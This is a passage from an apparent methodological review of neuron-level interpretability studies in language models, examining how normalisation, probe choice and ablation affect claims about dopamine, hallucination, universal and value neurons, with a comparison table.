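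For dopamine neurons, the researchers z-scored each dimension over the tokens of one response, then averaged the z-scores over each paragraph. This prevents a dimension's units from affecting its rank. However, the mean and standard deviation include later paragraphs, so the z-scores are useful for analysing a finished response, but the model couldn't have used them while writing it.

The evidence for dopamine neurons mostly concerns prediction. When the researchers used the probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs, its accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative. They did not ablate the dopamine neurons themselves, so it is unclear whether the models use them.

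### Hallucination neurons and universal neurons

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict when it would hallucinate, or give a plausible but false answer. Interventions linked the same neurons to over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a request when the model shouldn't. The neurons also predicted hallucinations in the base models, before fine-tuning, so they probably arise during pretraining.

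A classifier's accuracy on new datasets doesn't establish that the same neurons matter in each. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* points out that Gao and colleagues tested whether a classifier trained on one dataset worked on another, but did not measure how many of the same neurons were selected on each. Its own list of neurons for Gemma 3 4B changed greatly when a ridge penalty replaced the lasso. A lasso on raw activations also depends on the scale of each neuron's activations, so z-scoring could change the list too.

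In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights, without first choosing a concept to look for. They correlated the activations of every pair of MLP neurons over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close match in the other models.

Pearson correlation doesn't depend on scale, so z-scoring can't change these matches. GPT-2 uses ungated GELU neurons, so two equivalent neurons can't have opposite signs. In a gated model they could, with a correlation of −0.9 for example, and a search for the highest correlation would miss them. A match across copies is evidence that training tends to produce the neuron, but it doesn't show which concept the neuron encodes or how much the model relies on it.

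### Sorting the claims

The table's third column shows whether a neuron's units could affect its rank. The fourth shows whether anyone changed the neurons and measured the effect on data not used to choose them.

| Neurons | Score | Could units affect the ranking? | Intervention on new data | What changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (hidden-state) | probe weight | yes, on raw activations | not for the z-scored list | z-scoring |
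| Numbers (MLP) | linear or quadratic fit | no | none | the criterion |
| Chinese and English (MLP) | activation × gradient | no | clear for Chinese, not for English | a different score |
| Cultures (MLP) | firing rates | no | clear in two of three models | a different score |
| Personality traits (MLP) | average precision | no | none described | not tested |
| Value (hidden-state) | probe weight | yes | clear in layer 2 | not tested |
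| Dopamine (hidden-state) | probe weight after z-scoring | no | none | not tested |
| Hallucination in Gemma 3 4B (MLP) | lasso weight | yes, on raw activations | see below | a different penalty |
| Universal (MLP) | correlation | no | not relevant to a match | not tested |

For activation × gradient, "no" refers to function-preserving rescaling.

Claims about Chinese neurons and culture neurons have the best support, since they have both kinds of protection. But the evidence applies to groups of neurons. Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of all MLP neurons at a time, and the language test also removed neurons together, so neither result shows that the neuron ranked tenth matters more than the one ranked fiftieth.

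The number neurons encode number whatever the choice of units, but the audit didn't intervene on them, so it didn't test whether the models use them to count or compare. Intervening on the value neurons had a large effect, but their ranking could depend on units. Z-scoring might add other important dimensions to the list or remove some of the present ones, but zeroing the present list in layer 2 would still damage mathematical reasoning.

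Gao and colleagues report that controlled interventions on the hallucination neurons changed the models' over-compliance, which is a broader behaviour than hallucination. This supports the claim that the neurons affect how a model responds to requests, but gives less support to the claim that they are specific to false answers.

Only the part-of-speech list has changed in a direct test of z-scoring. The other changes in the last column came from using a different criterion, score or penalty, so counting them as effects of normalisation would exaggerate the evidence.

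### Can two different lists both be right?

When a list of important neurons changes after z-scoring, the reason may be that the model is redundant. If many neurons carry the same information, two lists with few neurons in common may both be valid. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad drew this conclusion from their probes. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for "an" are an example, since one neuron can largely replace the others.

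How well this defence works depends on the claim. "These 100 neurons are enough to tell plural from singular" can be true of several lists at once. But "These are the model's plural neurons" implies that the other neurons are different, so a second list that works equally well contradicts it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* makes the first kind of claim, reporting that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. That result would still hold if another group of 100 could do the same.

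Redundancy could also let almost any list of neurons work. In the experiments of Dalvi and colleagues, a new probe trained on the bottom 10% of neurons did not do much worse than one trained on the top 10%. If almost any list works, the success of a particular list is weak evidence that its neurons are special. Anyone who uses redundancy to defend two lists therefore needs to show that both do better than random lists of the same length.

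Two lists can also differ for reasons other than redundancy. The top 1% of value neurons in a base Qwen model and in a version trained further on maths had a Jaccard index of 0.283, so the lists shared about 44% of their dimensions, compared with 1% for random lists. The dimensions they did not share could be equally good substitutes, real changes from the extra training, or noise in the probes. The researchers did not measure how much the list varies when they retrain the probe on new responses from the same model, so all three explanations remain possible.

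For claims about use, ablation can test the redundancy defence. If two lists can replace each other, removing either one should do little harm, while removing both should do a lot. But removing the value neurons in layer 2 alone halved the model's accuracy on maths problems. If z-scoring produced a completely different list for that layer, redundancy could not explain the difference, because the neurons on the new list were present during the ablation and did not make up for the loss.
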